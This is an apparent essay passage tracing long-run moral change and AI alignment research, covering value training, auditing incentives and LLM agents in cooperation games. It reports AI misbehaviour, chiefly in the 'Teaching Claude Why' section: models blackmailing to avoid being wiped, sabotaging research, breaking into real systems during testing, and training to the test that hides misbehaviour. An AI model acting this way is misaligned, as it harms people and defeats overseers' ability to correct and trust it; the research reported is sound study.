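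One explanation of long-run moral change starts from the kinds of moral argument that people find relevant. Nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm and fairness, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity mostly move conservatives. People come across arguments on both sides of an issue, and are more likely to change their minds when an argument is of a kind they care about. If arguments about harm and fairness support one position better than the other, more people will move towards it than away from it. Liberals will move faster, because they have less reason to move back, but conservatives will move in the same direction.

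Even rare conversions can add up. Suppose 3 per cent of a position's liberal opponents change sides each year and 1 per cent of its liberal supporters change back. Liberal support that starts at 25 per cent reaches 53 per cent after twenty years and eventually levels off at 75 per cent. Suppose conservative opponents change sides at the same rate, but 2 per cent of conservative supporters change back each year because they also respond to arguments about authority and purity. Conservative support then rises from 25 to 47 per cent after twenty years and eventually levels off at 60 per cent. A researcher who followed a hundred people for a year would hardly notice either trend.

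To measure how well harm and fairness support a position, the researchers ask people which kinds of argument apply to each side of an issue, including the side they disagree with. If 60 per cent say harm is a reason in favour and 20 per cent say it is a reason against, the position leads by 0.4 on harm. Its "argument advantage" is the average of its leads on harm and fairness, so if it leads by 0.5 on fairness, its advantage is 0.45. On one list of American survey questions, same-sex marriage scores 0.47, banning pornography 0.00, and allowing abortion for any reason −0.01.

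In 2019 Strimling and colleagues tested the theory on 44 years of American polls covering 74 issues. Positions with a larger advantage were more popular among liberals and gained support faster among both liberals and conservatives. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, which gives the number of issues, opinion on gay rights moved quickly because the arguments against relied on authority and purity, while opinion on euthanasia moved slowly because both sides had strong arguments. Nautilus reports Strimling's further point that good arguments work only if people are discussing the question.

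Polls can't show that arguments caused the change. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) tested whether arguments can change opinions by giving 375 Americans moral arguments for a position on nine issues. Arguments about harm and fairness could sway people of all political views, whereas arguments about loyalty, authority and purity could sway conservatives. The moral concerns a person endorsed predicted which arguments would sway them. The theory depends on this link, though the experiment measured opinions, not votes or laws.

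If the theory is right, it supports the transformation reading, because people change their view of an issue without first expecting others to change theirs. It would also favour those who can't bargain, because a harm argument can be just as strong when the victim is a slave or a pig as when the victim could retaliate. On this account, people's values hardly change. Hume would have easily accepted that people who already care about harm come to see that a policy causes it.

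### Doubts about the theory

The researchers measured which arguments people found relevant near the end of the period whose trends they were explaining. By then supporters of same-sex marriage had won, and their arguments may have sounded better partly for that reason. Liberals and conservatives largely agree about which arguments apply to which side, which makes this bias somewhat less likely, but they have lived through the same history, and it may have influenced both groups. Predictions of future trends will be a fairer test.

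Psychologists have also found that moral opinions are unusually hard to change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) cite several studies in which people who saw an issue in moral terms were more likely to resist group pressure and persuasive arguments. *Disagreement Spillovers* (2024) describes moral stances as stable and tied to identity, and views on complex economic policies as easier to change. These findings are compatible with the Swedish theory if a few conversions a year are enough, or if young people form their views by hearing arguments that their parents ignored. But the more the change comes from new generations, the less it comes from persuading people who disagree.

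People also disagree about who is being harmed. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (2026) reports twelve studies in which political opponents made different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable. Both sides of the abortion debate talk about harm, for example. Defenders of slavery also talked about harm when they claimed that slaves were better off than English labourers. An argument from harm can't persuade people until they accept that the supposed victims are being harmed. Much of the purpose of the abolitionists' pamphlets and the autobiographies of former slaves was to convince readers of this.

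Conservatives fit the theory less well than liberals. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2022) found that liberals who discussed politics often were more likely to hold liberal opinions on moral issues, but among conservatives how often they discussed it made little difference. If arguments about harm and fairness persuade everyone, conservatives who hear more of them should become more liberal too. Conservatives may mostly talk to each other, or hear counterarguments that cancel the effect. Gallup's polls on same-sex marriage also fit the theory poorly. Support among Republicans reached 55 per cent in 2021 and 2022, then fell to 41 per cent in 2025, although the arguments were the same. Party leaders and loyalties can evidently reverse a trend, at least for a few years.

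Even a correct theory of opinion would not fully explain conduct. On Kaufmann and Pape's account, most Britons had condemned slavery for decades while British ships carried more and more slaves. Arguments from harm and fairness had changed opinion by about 1750, but it took a lost war, a committee and 102 petitions before the Commons first voted on abolishing the trade, in 1791, and the motion was defeated.

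## Teaching values to an AI model

Abolitionists spent decades getting Britons to act on an opinion that most of them already held. An AI model's developers can change its behaviour much more directly, by retraining it. But they still have to decide which values to teach, and they need a way to know whether the model will act on those values in situations its training never covered.

### How a model gets its dispositions

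A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers begin with a stage called pretraining, in which they train the model on an enormous amount of human writing. The training process compares each prediction with what the author wrote and slightly adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's output. After this stage, the model can continue a sermon, a sales pitch or a blackmail note, but it has no consistent character.

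Developers then fine-tune the model to make some kinds of text more likely than others. They may give it examples of good answers to imitate, train it to produce the kind of answer people prefer when they compare two, or reward it automatically, for instance when a program it has written works. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also writes down the character it is aiming for. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe this document, *Claude's Constitution*, as crucial to the training process. According to Axios's *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company is betting that a model that can reason about values will be safer than one that only follows guardrails.

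A moral argument changes a person's preferences only if she accepts it, but training can change what a model tends to do in a given situation even if the training data contain no arguments. The same training methods could teach a model to blackmail people, so their success is not evidence that the values they teach are good.

Rewards also work differently in training. A taxpayer who declares her income only because she fears a fine will stop declaring it if the fines end, but a model keeps the dispositions that training rewarded after the rewards end, because they are now part of its weights. The rewards therefore have something like a preference effect on the model, while the fines have only an incentive effect on the taxpayer.

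### What moral text records

On Binmore's theory, people learn how much weight to give each other's gains by copying those around them, and the weights tend to reflect power. A language model learns from what these people wrote. If its training text came entirely from eighteenth-century Britain, it would learn that a poor relation's fair share of the best dish is smaller than other people's, and would probably describe giving them less as good manners.

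Modern judgements also favour the powerful. In experiments on everyday dealings between two people, participants gave more moral leeway to the person with better alternatives. A model that learned to predict such judgements would learn the same bias. The written record favours the powerful too, because most enslaved people left no writing and animals such as pigs cannot write.

But the record also contains arguments against these conventions. A model trained on planters' defences of slavery was probably also trained on abolitionist pamphlets and the autobiographies of former slaves. It can learn from these pamphlets and autobiographies how to criticise an accepted rule for the harm it does, and apply the same criticism to cases their writers never considered. If Strimling and his colleagues are right that arguments about harm and fairness gradually win people over, recent text also records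 the results of those arguments.

Some training data leaves out moral arguments. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that preference ratings record which option people chose but not why. Suppose a developer had ratings of slavery from Britons in 1700 and in 1850. The two sets would differ, but they wouldn't show that the later raters had reasons for rejecting the earlier view, so the change would look like a change of taste.

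Written principles can include reasons but are often vague. Edelman and colleagues give the example of a model that has to "be helpful" to a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. They also worry that political slogans will end up in written principles, and that the principles will serve whoever has cultural or political power. They would prefer a more structured record of values that links each value to the reasons for it, but describe this approach as still mostly theoretical.

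A model that predicts text well has to be able to write both as a planter and as an abolitionist, so pretraining doesn't settle which side it takes. The developer chooses between them during fine-tuning. Binmore could say that this only moves the choice of social indices from a whole society to a company, whose decision will reflect the power of its customers, investors and regulators. An abolitionist could answer that the company can at least choose social indices that the people affected could never have won by bargaining.

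### Moral rewards in simple games

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion weights, to play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and rewarded it for moral choices. Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got 0. The prompt included the payoffs and the opponent's last move, but labelled the two choices only "action1" and "action2". In the main experiments, the opponent played tit for tat, copying the model's previous move.

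| Reward during training | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| Its own payoff | Defect |
| −3 for defecting after the opponent had cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never defect against a cooperator, and usually cooperate |
| The sum of both players' payoffs | Cooperate |
| Its own payoff, with the same penalty of 3 | Cooperate about half the time, and avoid defecting against a cooperator |

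The penalty works like guilt in the earlier account of social norms. Defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so a penalty of 3 leaves the model 2 worse off if it defects after the opponent has cooperated. Tennant and colleagues also trained some models to be selfish first and then switched them to a moral reward, which led them to partly unlearn their selfish strategy.

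The researchers then tested the models on four other games, including a repeated Stag Hunt, with the actions renamed. Models trained only on the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator. The model rewarded for the sum of payoffs nearly always cooperated, even in games where defecting would have increased the sum.

The payoffs in training may explain why. The two players' total was 6 if both cooperated, 4 if one did and 2 if neither did, so each player's cooperation always added 2 to the total. A model that always cooperated therefore scored as well as one that worked out how to maximise the total. Training did not reward the harder rule more than the simpler one, and the model's play in that game could not have shown which it had learned.

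The model's behaviour also changed when Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", because it had learned to associate each name with a kind of move.

Newer work suggests that more varied training helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) rewarded Claude models for responding well to harmful requests. In some versions, they added descriptions of unneeded software tools and more varied background instructions. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved slightly faster on quite different tests.

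### Do reasons help?

Those tests put the model in a fictional situation where it could achieve a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In one, the model reads emails showing that a man who is about to have it wiped is having an affair.

Kutasov and colleagues think the Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail mainly because of gaps in their safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations. When a model could act for itself, it fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, which probably included science fiction about AI systems that turn on people. It also misbehaved more often when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude.

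The researchers tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour, average of three tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with the assistant's ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | about 1% |
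| The same advice before Claude had rewritten it to fit the constitution | 19% |

The assistant resisted temptation in every example, whether or not it gave reasons, so the difference between 15 and 3 per cent came from the reasons it gave. Similarly, the golden rule affected the Berkeley students for longer than the plain suggestion did.

The reasons may work differently in a model, though. A student could ask herself whether she agreed with the golden rule, whereas the model was learning to produce a certain kind of text. For the model, a reason may just be useful information about what the example is meant to teach. When an assistant in an example doesn't blackmail an engineer, its action alone doesn't show whether it thinks blackmail is wrong, expects it to fail, or hasn't noticed the opportunity.

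The most efficient examples were those of advice, where the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to discuss it. About 3 million tokens of advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit.

Training a model on cases similar to those in the test improved its test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training.

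In another experiment, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail, and the benefit lasted through later training with rewards. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had done more than memorise it. But their answers differed when they were asked about Claude's views and about their own, so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

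Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they don't fully understand why the methods work. They also don't expect such training to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

Later reports from Anthropic are mixed. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) reports that Claude trained other models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. It succeeded with all ten without making the models less capable. The better scores are encouraging, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had excellent scores too. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents, in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security testing, partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow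 task.

Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on what happens inside models, is more pessimistic about training in general. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he reports that alignment training often fails to generalise, so attempts to shape Claude's character may change how it acts in only a few kinds of situation. This is compatible with the success of the advice and the stories, since Kutasov and colleagues had to try many sets of examples to find ones that worked. Developers can clearly change a model's dispositions, but they are much worse at predicting which situations a change will affect.

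### Designing the incentives instead

The economist Gary Becker modelled criminals as people who weigh what they can gain from a crime against the likelihood and severity of punishment. On this view, a government can reduce crime without making anyone more virtuous. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies the idea to AI models. One model, the solver, does a task, and another, the auditor, may check the result. Training rewards or penalises both according to what the checks find. The developer keeps adjusting the rewards to find ones that lead the pair to an equilibrium in which the solver behaves well. In experiments with coding agents, the best version of this method led to about 32 per cent fewer made-up solutions from the solver than the strongest alternative did.

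The auditor is a player too, like the police officers and judges in Binmore's account. Suppose the solver saves effort worth 2 points by giving a bad answer but loses 10 points if caught. It then has reason to work honestly if the auditor checks at least 20 per cent of its answers. Suppose also that the auditor loses 1 point for each check and gains 10 for each bad answer it catches. Checking is then worthwhile only if at least 10 per cent of answers are bad.

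If the solver were always honest, the auditor would stop checking, and the solver could then cheat. In equilibrium, 10 per cent of answers are bad and the auditor checks 20 per cent of all answers. Doubling the solver's penalty to 20 lets the auditor check half as often, but the share of bad answers stays at 10 per cent. The developer can reduce that share by making checks easier or rewarding the auditor more. If the auditor earned 50 for each bad answer it caught, only 2 per cent of answers would be bad. The developer could also check the auditor occasionally and penalise it for missing bad answers.

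### Training a model to imagine an agreement

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes that models should do what the people affected by a decision would agree to. Negotiating over every decision would take too long, so a model has to approximate the agreement by following a rule that people have already agreed on, asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or simulating a negotiation.

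They measure how good an arrangement x is by multiplying together the gains it brings to each of the N people affected:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x).

A person's gain is what they get from the arrangement minus what they would get without cooperating. The best arrangement has the largest product of everyone's gains, so it is the Nash bargaining solution, which Binmore uses to measure power. The model should think in whatever way gives the largest expected product after subtracting a penalty for the effort of thinking. If following a rule gives a product of 10 with a penalty of 1, and simulating a negotiation gives 12 with a penalty of 4, the model should follow the rule (9 against 8). If the products are ten times as large but the penalties stay the same, it should simulate the negotiation (116 against 99).

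For example, a town may ban loud noise after 10 pm, but all the neighbours may have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A model that interprets the rule as a rough summary of what people would agree to can infer that an exception is reasonable.

Levine and colleagues tested four ways of instructing existing models on 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one case, the agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom it couldn't contact. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules used little computing but did badly on those cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation were nearly always right but used the most computing. When the instructions let a model choose between the two methods, it often saved the negotiation for the hard cases, and its accuracy and use of computing fell in between.

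An answer is "right" here if it agrees with the researchers, who wrote the cases and used their own theory to decide the correct answers. The experiment shows that models can follow the theory with fairly modest resources, but it can't show that the theory gives good answers.

### When nobody is watching

Suppose the plumber from the earlier example uses an AI model as her bookkeeper, and it finds the cash payments on which she owes £1,000 of tax. She hasn't mentioned them, and the tax office will never check.

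If its developers have taught the model honesty and that training carries over to bookkeeping, it will tell her that she ought to declare the money. The developers can't be sure of this from test results, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. They can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. His team is therefore working on ways to inspect the model's internal activity directly.

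A bookkeeper that responded only to its chance of getting caught would leave the payments out. But a trained model may not recalculate that chance each time. If it couldn't tell during training which of its work the auditor would check, it had to be honest throughout, and it may stay honest when the checks stop. In that case the incentives have instilled a value. If it could tell, training may have taught it to be honest only where auditors look. Auditing theory doesn't yet solve this problem. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives efficient ways to check agents who may cheat, even on pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium they will choose, but leaves noisy or partial checks to future work.

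A model that imagined an agreement among taxpayers would probably conclude that everyone should declare their income. The theory doesn't explain why the model would act on that conclusion, since nothing binds it to an agreement it has only imagined. An unobserved model also has to imagine every taxpayer's side of the negotiation, and the motivated reasoning that Anthropic found could easily lead it to imagine that the others wouldn't mind some income going undeclared.

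This is one reason to take seriously a criticism that Stanford and Poulin make in *The difference between street parking and slavery*, a commentary on a related theory by Levine and others about how people make moral judgements. They object that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside and not theirs to change or ignore, which is very unlike making a bargain. A bookkeeper that thought of honesty this way would have less room to negotiate with itself.

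### When those affected have no power

Suppose a farmer asks a model to redesign his pig sheds as cheaply as possible. The pigs can't bargain with the model or report it to an auditor.

If developers taught a model to care about animals, it could at least tell the farmer what the cheapest design would do to the pigs. It wouldn't need a threat or promise from the pigs to do this, just as the students at Riverside didn't need one from animals to buy less meat. But the pigs would depend entirely on the developers, who have customers to please and may prefer a model that doesn't lecture farmers.

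Incentives protect the pigs only if the developer tells the auditor to penalise cruelty. Becker's theory has the same limit, since it explains how to deter crime but not what should be a crime. If AI models had existed in 1750, a well-designed system of audits could have made them reliably return runaway slaves to their owners.

Imagined agreements work less well in such cases because the formula starts from what each party would have without cooperating. Suppose that slavery gives an owner 8 and the person he enslaves 1, and that emancipation would give them 3 and 9. The owner would lose 5, so he would refuse. If the two could transfer payoffs, the formula would require the freed person to give the owner 6.5, leaving the owner with 9.5 and the freed person with 2.5. Parliament's apprenticeship scheme, which made freed people keep working for their former owners, was a little like this.

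Levine and colleagues require agreements to be free of coercion. When a model applies fixed weights instead of simulating a negotiation, they suggest giving everyone's welfare equal weight as a reasonable default. If the ban on coercion also rules out a starting point that depends on force, the freed person owes nothing. But someone then has to decide which starting points are acceptable, as Gauthier did.

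Even then, the formula doesn't fit pigs or future people. It is unclear what a pig bred for the farm would have without the farmer, and a person born in 2200 has no present position to fall back on. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the psychological theory struggles to explain people's moral judgements about both groups. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian models* that when the parties are unequal, such theories need principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. In *Agreements and disagreements with resource rational contractualism*, the theory's proponents revise some of their ideas in response to the commentaries, which they say helped clarify the theory's limits.

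In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin, who also worked on the AI proposal, suggest changing it to centre on impartial deliberation. An impartial model could ignore the owner's power to refuse and give weight to the pigs' interests even though they have nothing to offer. Self-interested bargaining can't produce that impartiality, so developers would have to instil it in the model, as they would any other value.

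## Trained values when AI agents meet other agents

The plumber whose AI bookkeeper tells her to declare £1,000 can replace it with one that keeps quiet. Her bookkeeper may also deal with other firms' AI agents, whose developers may not have taught them to be honest. Binmore would ask whether anyone gains by abandoning an honest model, as he does of any arrangement. A model can keep its values after training and still go out of use because other agents exploit the people who rely on it, or because those people switch to another model.

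### A visible commitment to cooperate

Gauthier's constrained maximisers do well only if others can recognise them, and people's dispositions are hard to judge. An AI agent might be easier to recognise if it carried a label that others could check. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which each person plays a single Prisoners' Dilemma with a random stranger and has an AI agent make her move. She can choose a "moral" AI that can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one that does whatever she would prefer. Each player sees the other's choice of AI before either moves.

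Let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from cooperating with a defector. A share x of the population are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction b from mutual cooperation, with R + b > T. The rest are selfish. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if there are enough of them, which means that x is at least

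(P − S)/(R + b − T + P − S).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and b = 3, this is 1/2. If only 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, everyone defects and gets 1.

With a moral AI, a conditional cooperator no longer has to convince anyone of her good intentions. Other conditional cooperators see the label and cooperate, because mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them and cheating only 5. Selfish people see the label too, and defect. Her commitment gains her R + b − P = 5 when it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, and loses her P − S = 1 when she meets a selfish stranger. Some people will therefore adopt moral AI once x is more than

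(P − S)/(R + b − S),

which is 1/6 here. Cooperation can start with a third as many conditional cooperators as it would otherwise need.

They don't all adopt it. Those who keep an unconstrained AI still cooperate with anyone whose AI is moral, so the more people commit, the fewer are left whose behaviour another commitment would change. Ao and Wu's formulas give these material payoffs:

| Conditional cooperators in the population | Share of them choosing moral AI | Payoff with moral AI | Payoff of the other conditional cooperators | Payoff of selfish people |
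|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, everyone earns more than the 1 they would get without AI, but selfish people earn the most. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches a sixth, at which point nobody wants moral AI. Moral AI therefore reduces demand for itself, because it lets selfish people profit from conditional cooperators, the only people who want it. Without AI, both types would have earned the same and the share would have stayed at 40 per cent.

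The model predicts the direction of change but not its speed. It also leaves out families, schools and arguments, which can pass on values that don't benefit the people who hold them. If these produced new conditional cooperators fast enough, the erosion would stop.

Making the label more visible helps cooperation but also speeds its decline. If strangers notice the label only 80 per cent of the time, people stop adopting moral AI when conditional cooperators fall to 21 per cent, which leaves more of them than if strangers always noticed the label. In practice, strangers can learn much less from labels than they do in the model. Under one emerging standard, each agent publishes a card with its provider, version and capabilities, but the card doesn't certify what the agent will refuse to do.

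### Refusal and retaliation

A constrained maximiser plays hawk against anyone she expects to cheat. Ao and Wu's moral AI can't do this, so its user has no protection. Ao and Wu also consider a version in which people can refuse to deal with a stranger after seeing the stranger's AI. In one equilibrium everyone adopts moral AI, even selfish people, because nobody will deal with them otherwise. Everyone earns 3, so selfishness has no advantage. But in other equilibria selfish people still do better, so the right to refuse protects cooperators only if people expect each other to use it.

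Repeated dealings would normally help too, through the threat of retaliation, but an AI that can never defect can't retaliate. A selfish partner who met it every day could take 5 each time and leave its user with nothing. Alger and Weibull's altruists, who were too kind to punish, had the same weakness.

A cooperative disposition should therefore last longer if the model stops cooperating with cheats. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) supports this with simulations of people dividing money with AI agents. When the simulated people strongly favoured whatever paid best, agents that always made generous offers gave them little reason to insist on fair treatment. Agents that adjusted their offers to the other side's behaviour did more to sustain fairness. But an agent has to recognise cheats to stop cooperating with them, and a cheat may find it easier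 to avoid recognition by renaming an AI agent than by moving to a new village.

### What contracts leave out

Contracts could make the agents' character less important, but Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that contracts can't make it irrelevant. In their games, an agent chooses whether to cooperate and how much effort to make. A contract can cover cooperation but not effort, which nobody else can observe.

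Their method for adding effort works on Binmore's Prisoners' Dilemma. With his payoffs multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions, mutual defection gives Adam and Eve 10 each. If a contract rules out defection, they are left with this game:

| | Eve works hard | Eve slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Adam works hard** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **Adam slacks** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

The best total is 44, when both players work hard, but this isn't an equilibrium because either player would gain 2 by slacking. In equilibrium, one works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 43. If they can't settle who does which, each works hard a third of the time and they average 20 each. Prosocial players, who also care about the total, can reach 22 each if each values the other's payoff at least two thirds as much as their own.

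In this example, the contract takes selfish players from 10 to about 20, and values add at most another 2. Values would add more in jobs where hidden effort matters more, such as checking a bridge design.

Huang and colleagues tested five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff and others to maximise the group's total, and gave a third set neither instruction. The agents played with no contract, an unenforced agreement, or a contract enforced by a computer program. The table gives the percentage of games that reached the best total when effort was hidden, averaged over the models.

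| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners' Dilemma, own payoff | 0 | 10 | 39 |
| Prisoners' Dilemma, neither | 9 | 89 | 87 |
| Prisoners' Dilemma, group total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stag Hunt, own payoff | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| Stag Hunt, neither | 28 | 94 | 82 |
| Stag Hunt, group total | 100 | 100 | 98 |

Under enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated 82 per cent of the time in the Prisoners' Dilemma and 98 per cent in the Stag Hunt, but they often slacked when they could choose how much effort to make. When the researchers removed that choice, selfish agents came within 16 percentage points of prosocial ones, a difference that could be due to chance. So good incentives can make values nearly unnecessary, but only if the contract covers everything that matters. Huang and colleagues also prove that contracts must fall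 short in some settings, but their proof assumes that no contract available in those settings can make the best outcome an equilibrium. How often real contracts are that limited is an open question.

Unsurprisingly, agents told to maximise the total did so. The agents given neither instruction are more informative. Without a contract they usually behaved selfishly, and Huang and colleagues estimate that four of the five models put almost no weight on the group's total. But after making an agreement they mostly worked hard, even when nobody enforced it, much like the people in public goods experiments who keep their promises.

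The researchers also had agents fish from a shared pond for several months. The most prosocial group caught about 120 units more in total than the least prosocial one, while unenforced agreements raised the total catch by about 30. Enforced contracts didn't raise it, because the agents set catch limits too low and rarely revised them. But a single selfish agent could make a prosocial group's fishery collapse.

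### Effort that nobody rewards

Safety checks are a common kind of hidden effort, because one agent does the work and another benefits. In Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a cost k to find out which option in another agent's task is dangerous and then warn it. In the simplest version, a successful warning is worth 1 to the pair, and the agent that did the checking receives a share α of that. Checking is in its own interest only if

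α > 0.35 + k.

If k is 0.1, it needs more than 45 per cent of the benefit, although checking is worthwhile for the pair whatever the split.

GPT-5.6 Sol followed this rule almost exactly, never checking when its share was just below the threshold and always checking when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 checked in 46 per cent of cases where checking left it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 98 per cent. All three models had correctly worked out which choice would earn them more. In their explanations, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

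That looks like a trained value persisting despite a bad incentive, but the behaviour did not carry over to the full game, in which the other agent also had to choose and both had to relay warnings. In that game, Fable checked 56 per cent of the time when checking was free and only 6 per cent when k was 0.15, although the pair would still have earned more if both had checked.

Optimising for results can also remove a model's effort to check. Malenfant used a program that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score. With the new instructions, Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22 per cent of games to 100 per cent, while its rate of checking fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. It had learned that the dangerous option always looked the most valuable. When Malenfant broke that pattern, success fell to 12.5 per cent. Instructions developed by rewarding checks only when they improved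 the outcome restored both checking and success, whether or not the pattern held.

### Telling a model what a community believes

Learning that their neighbours approved of women working gave the Saudi husbands a reason to act on their own approval. A model can use the same kind of information to take advantage of people. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) asked three open models to advise a user playing a Snowdrift game, in which each player would rather leave a job to the other but would do it alone if necessary. If both players cooperated, each got $2.25. If only one did, the cooperator got $1.50 and the other player got $3. If neither did, both got nothing.

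The researchers told the models what percentage of the community thought cooperation was good. When they didn't say how to use this figure, cooperation generally fell as the figure rose. With the simplest instructions, cooperation collapsed when the figure reached about 67 per cent. One would expect this from a selfish player who treats the figure as the chance that the other player will cooperate. If that chance is p, cooperating yields 1.5 + 0.75p on average and defecting yields 3p, so defecting is better once p is above 2/3.

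When the instructions added that the user cared about money, fitting in with the community and being consistent, the trend reversed, and the models cooperated more as community support rose. The reversal may have been obedience to the user rather than respect for the norm, and Klingborg and colleagues couldn't rule out simple conformity or flattery.

In a Prisoners' Dilemma, the same instructions led to substantial cooperation once more than half the community supported it. But when the models also had to recommend a public statement of belief, they endorsed cooperation but almost never cooperated. The statement may have been an easy way to fit in, as it is for Elster's politicians. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's stated support for a norm to predict whether it will follow that norm.

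### From prompted games to deployed systems

In most of these experiments, the agents got their values from a sentence in the instructions. Deployed models get theirs through training, and those values may be harder or easier to override. The agents in the games are also given the payoffs as numbers, while a real purchasing agent has to work out what is at stake and may have to answer to customers, managers and courts.

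Results also vary widely between games. Huang and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.4 Mini gives no weight to the group's total, but *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) finds a strong cooperative bias in the strategies that model writes. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some apparent cooperation is just a default. In its experiment, groups of six agents contributed to a fund that would prevent a disaster. Four of the five models tested contributed about as much when there was no risk of disaster, and so no benefit from contributing, as when the risk was high. When the instructions said that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed far less at zero risk.

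Testing a model only against copies of itself can hide weaknesses. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always contributed exactly enough to reach the target. When Qwen3-235B, which tended to give nothing in the last round, replaced one of the six, the groups reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

Prompted games are good for finding ways cooperation can fail, such as a missed last payment or a contract that ignores effort, but they are a poor guide to how often deployed systems will fail in those ways.

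### When users choose the model

People can change their software much faster than a population changes its preferences. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, who each chose one of three models and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Each user compared earnings with a random other user, and was more likely to copy the other's choices if the other had earned more. The table shows the final population and its welfare, scaled from 0 (the worst possible result) to 100 (the best).

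| Game | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

In small groups, collective users sometimes meet only each other by chance, and then they do well enough for others to copy them. This rarely happens in groups of 64. Large groups also weaken the incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, a player got back 0.5 of each unit she gave in a group of four, but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't punish a specific player for defecting. Willis and colleagues also left out brand loyalty, the inconvenience of switching and any preference for a decent assistant, all of which would slow the decline.

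Which model does best also depends on whom users compare themselves with. Huynh and colleagues simulated users who copied better-paid models. When the population was a single group of six, the low contributor Qwen3-235B did best because it always earned more than its groupmates, even as it made them fail. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when the risk of disaster was moderate or high, because a model that makes every group it joins fail loses out to models in groups that succeed.

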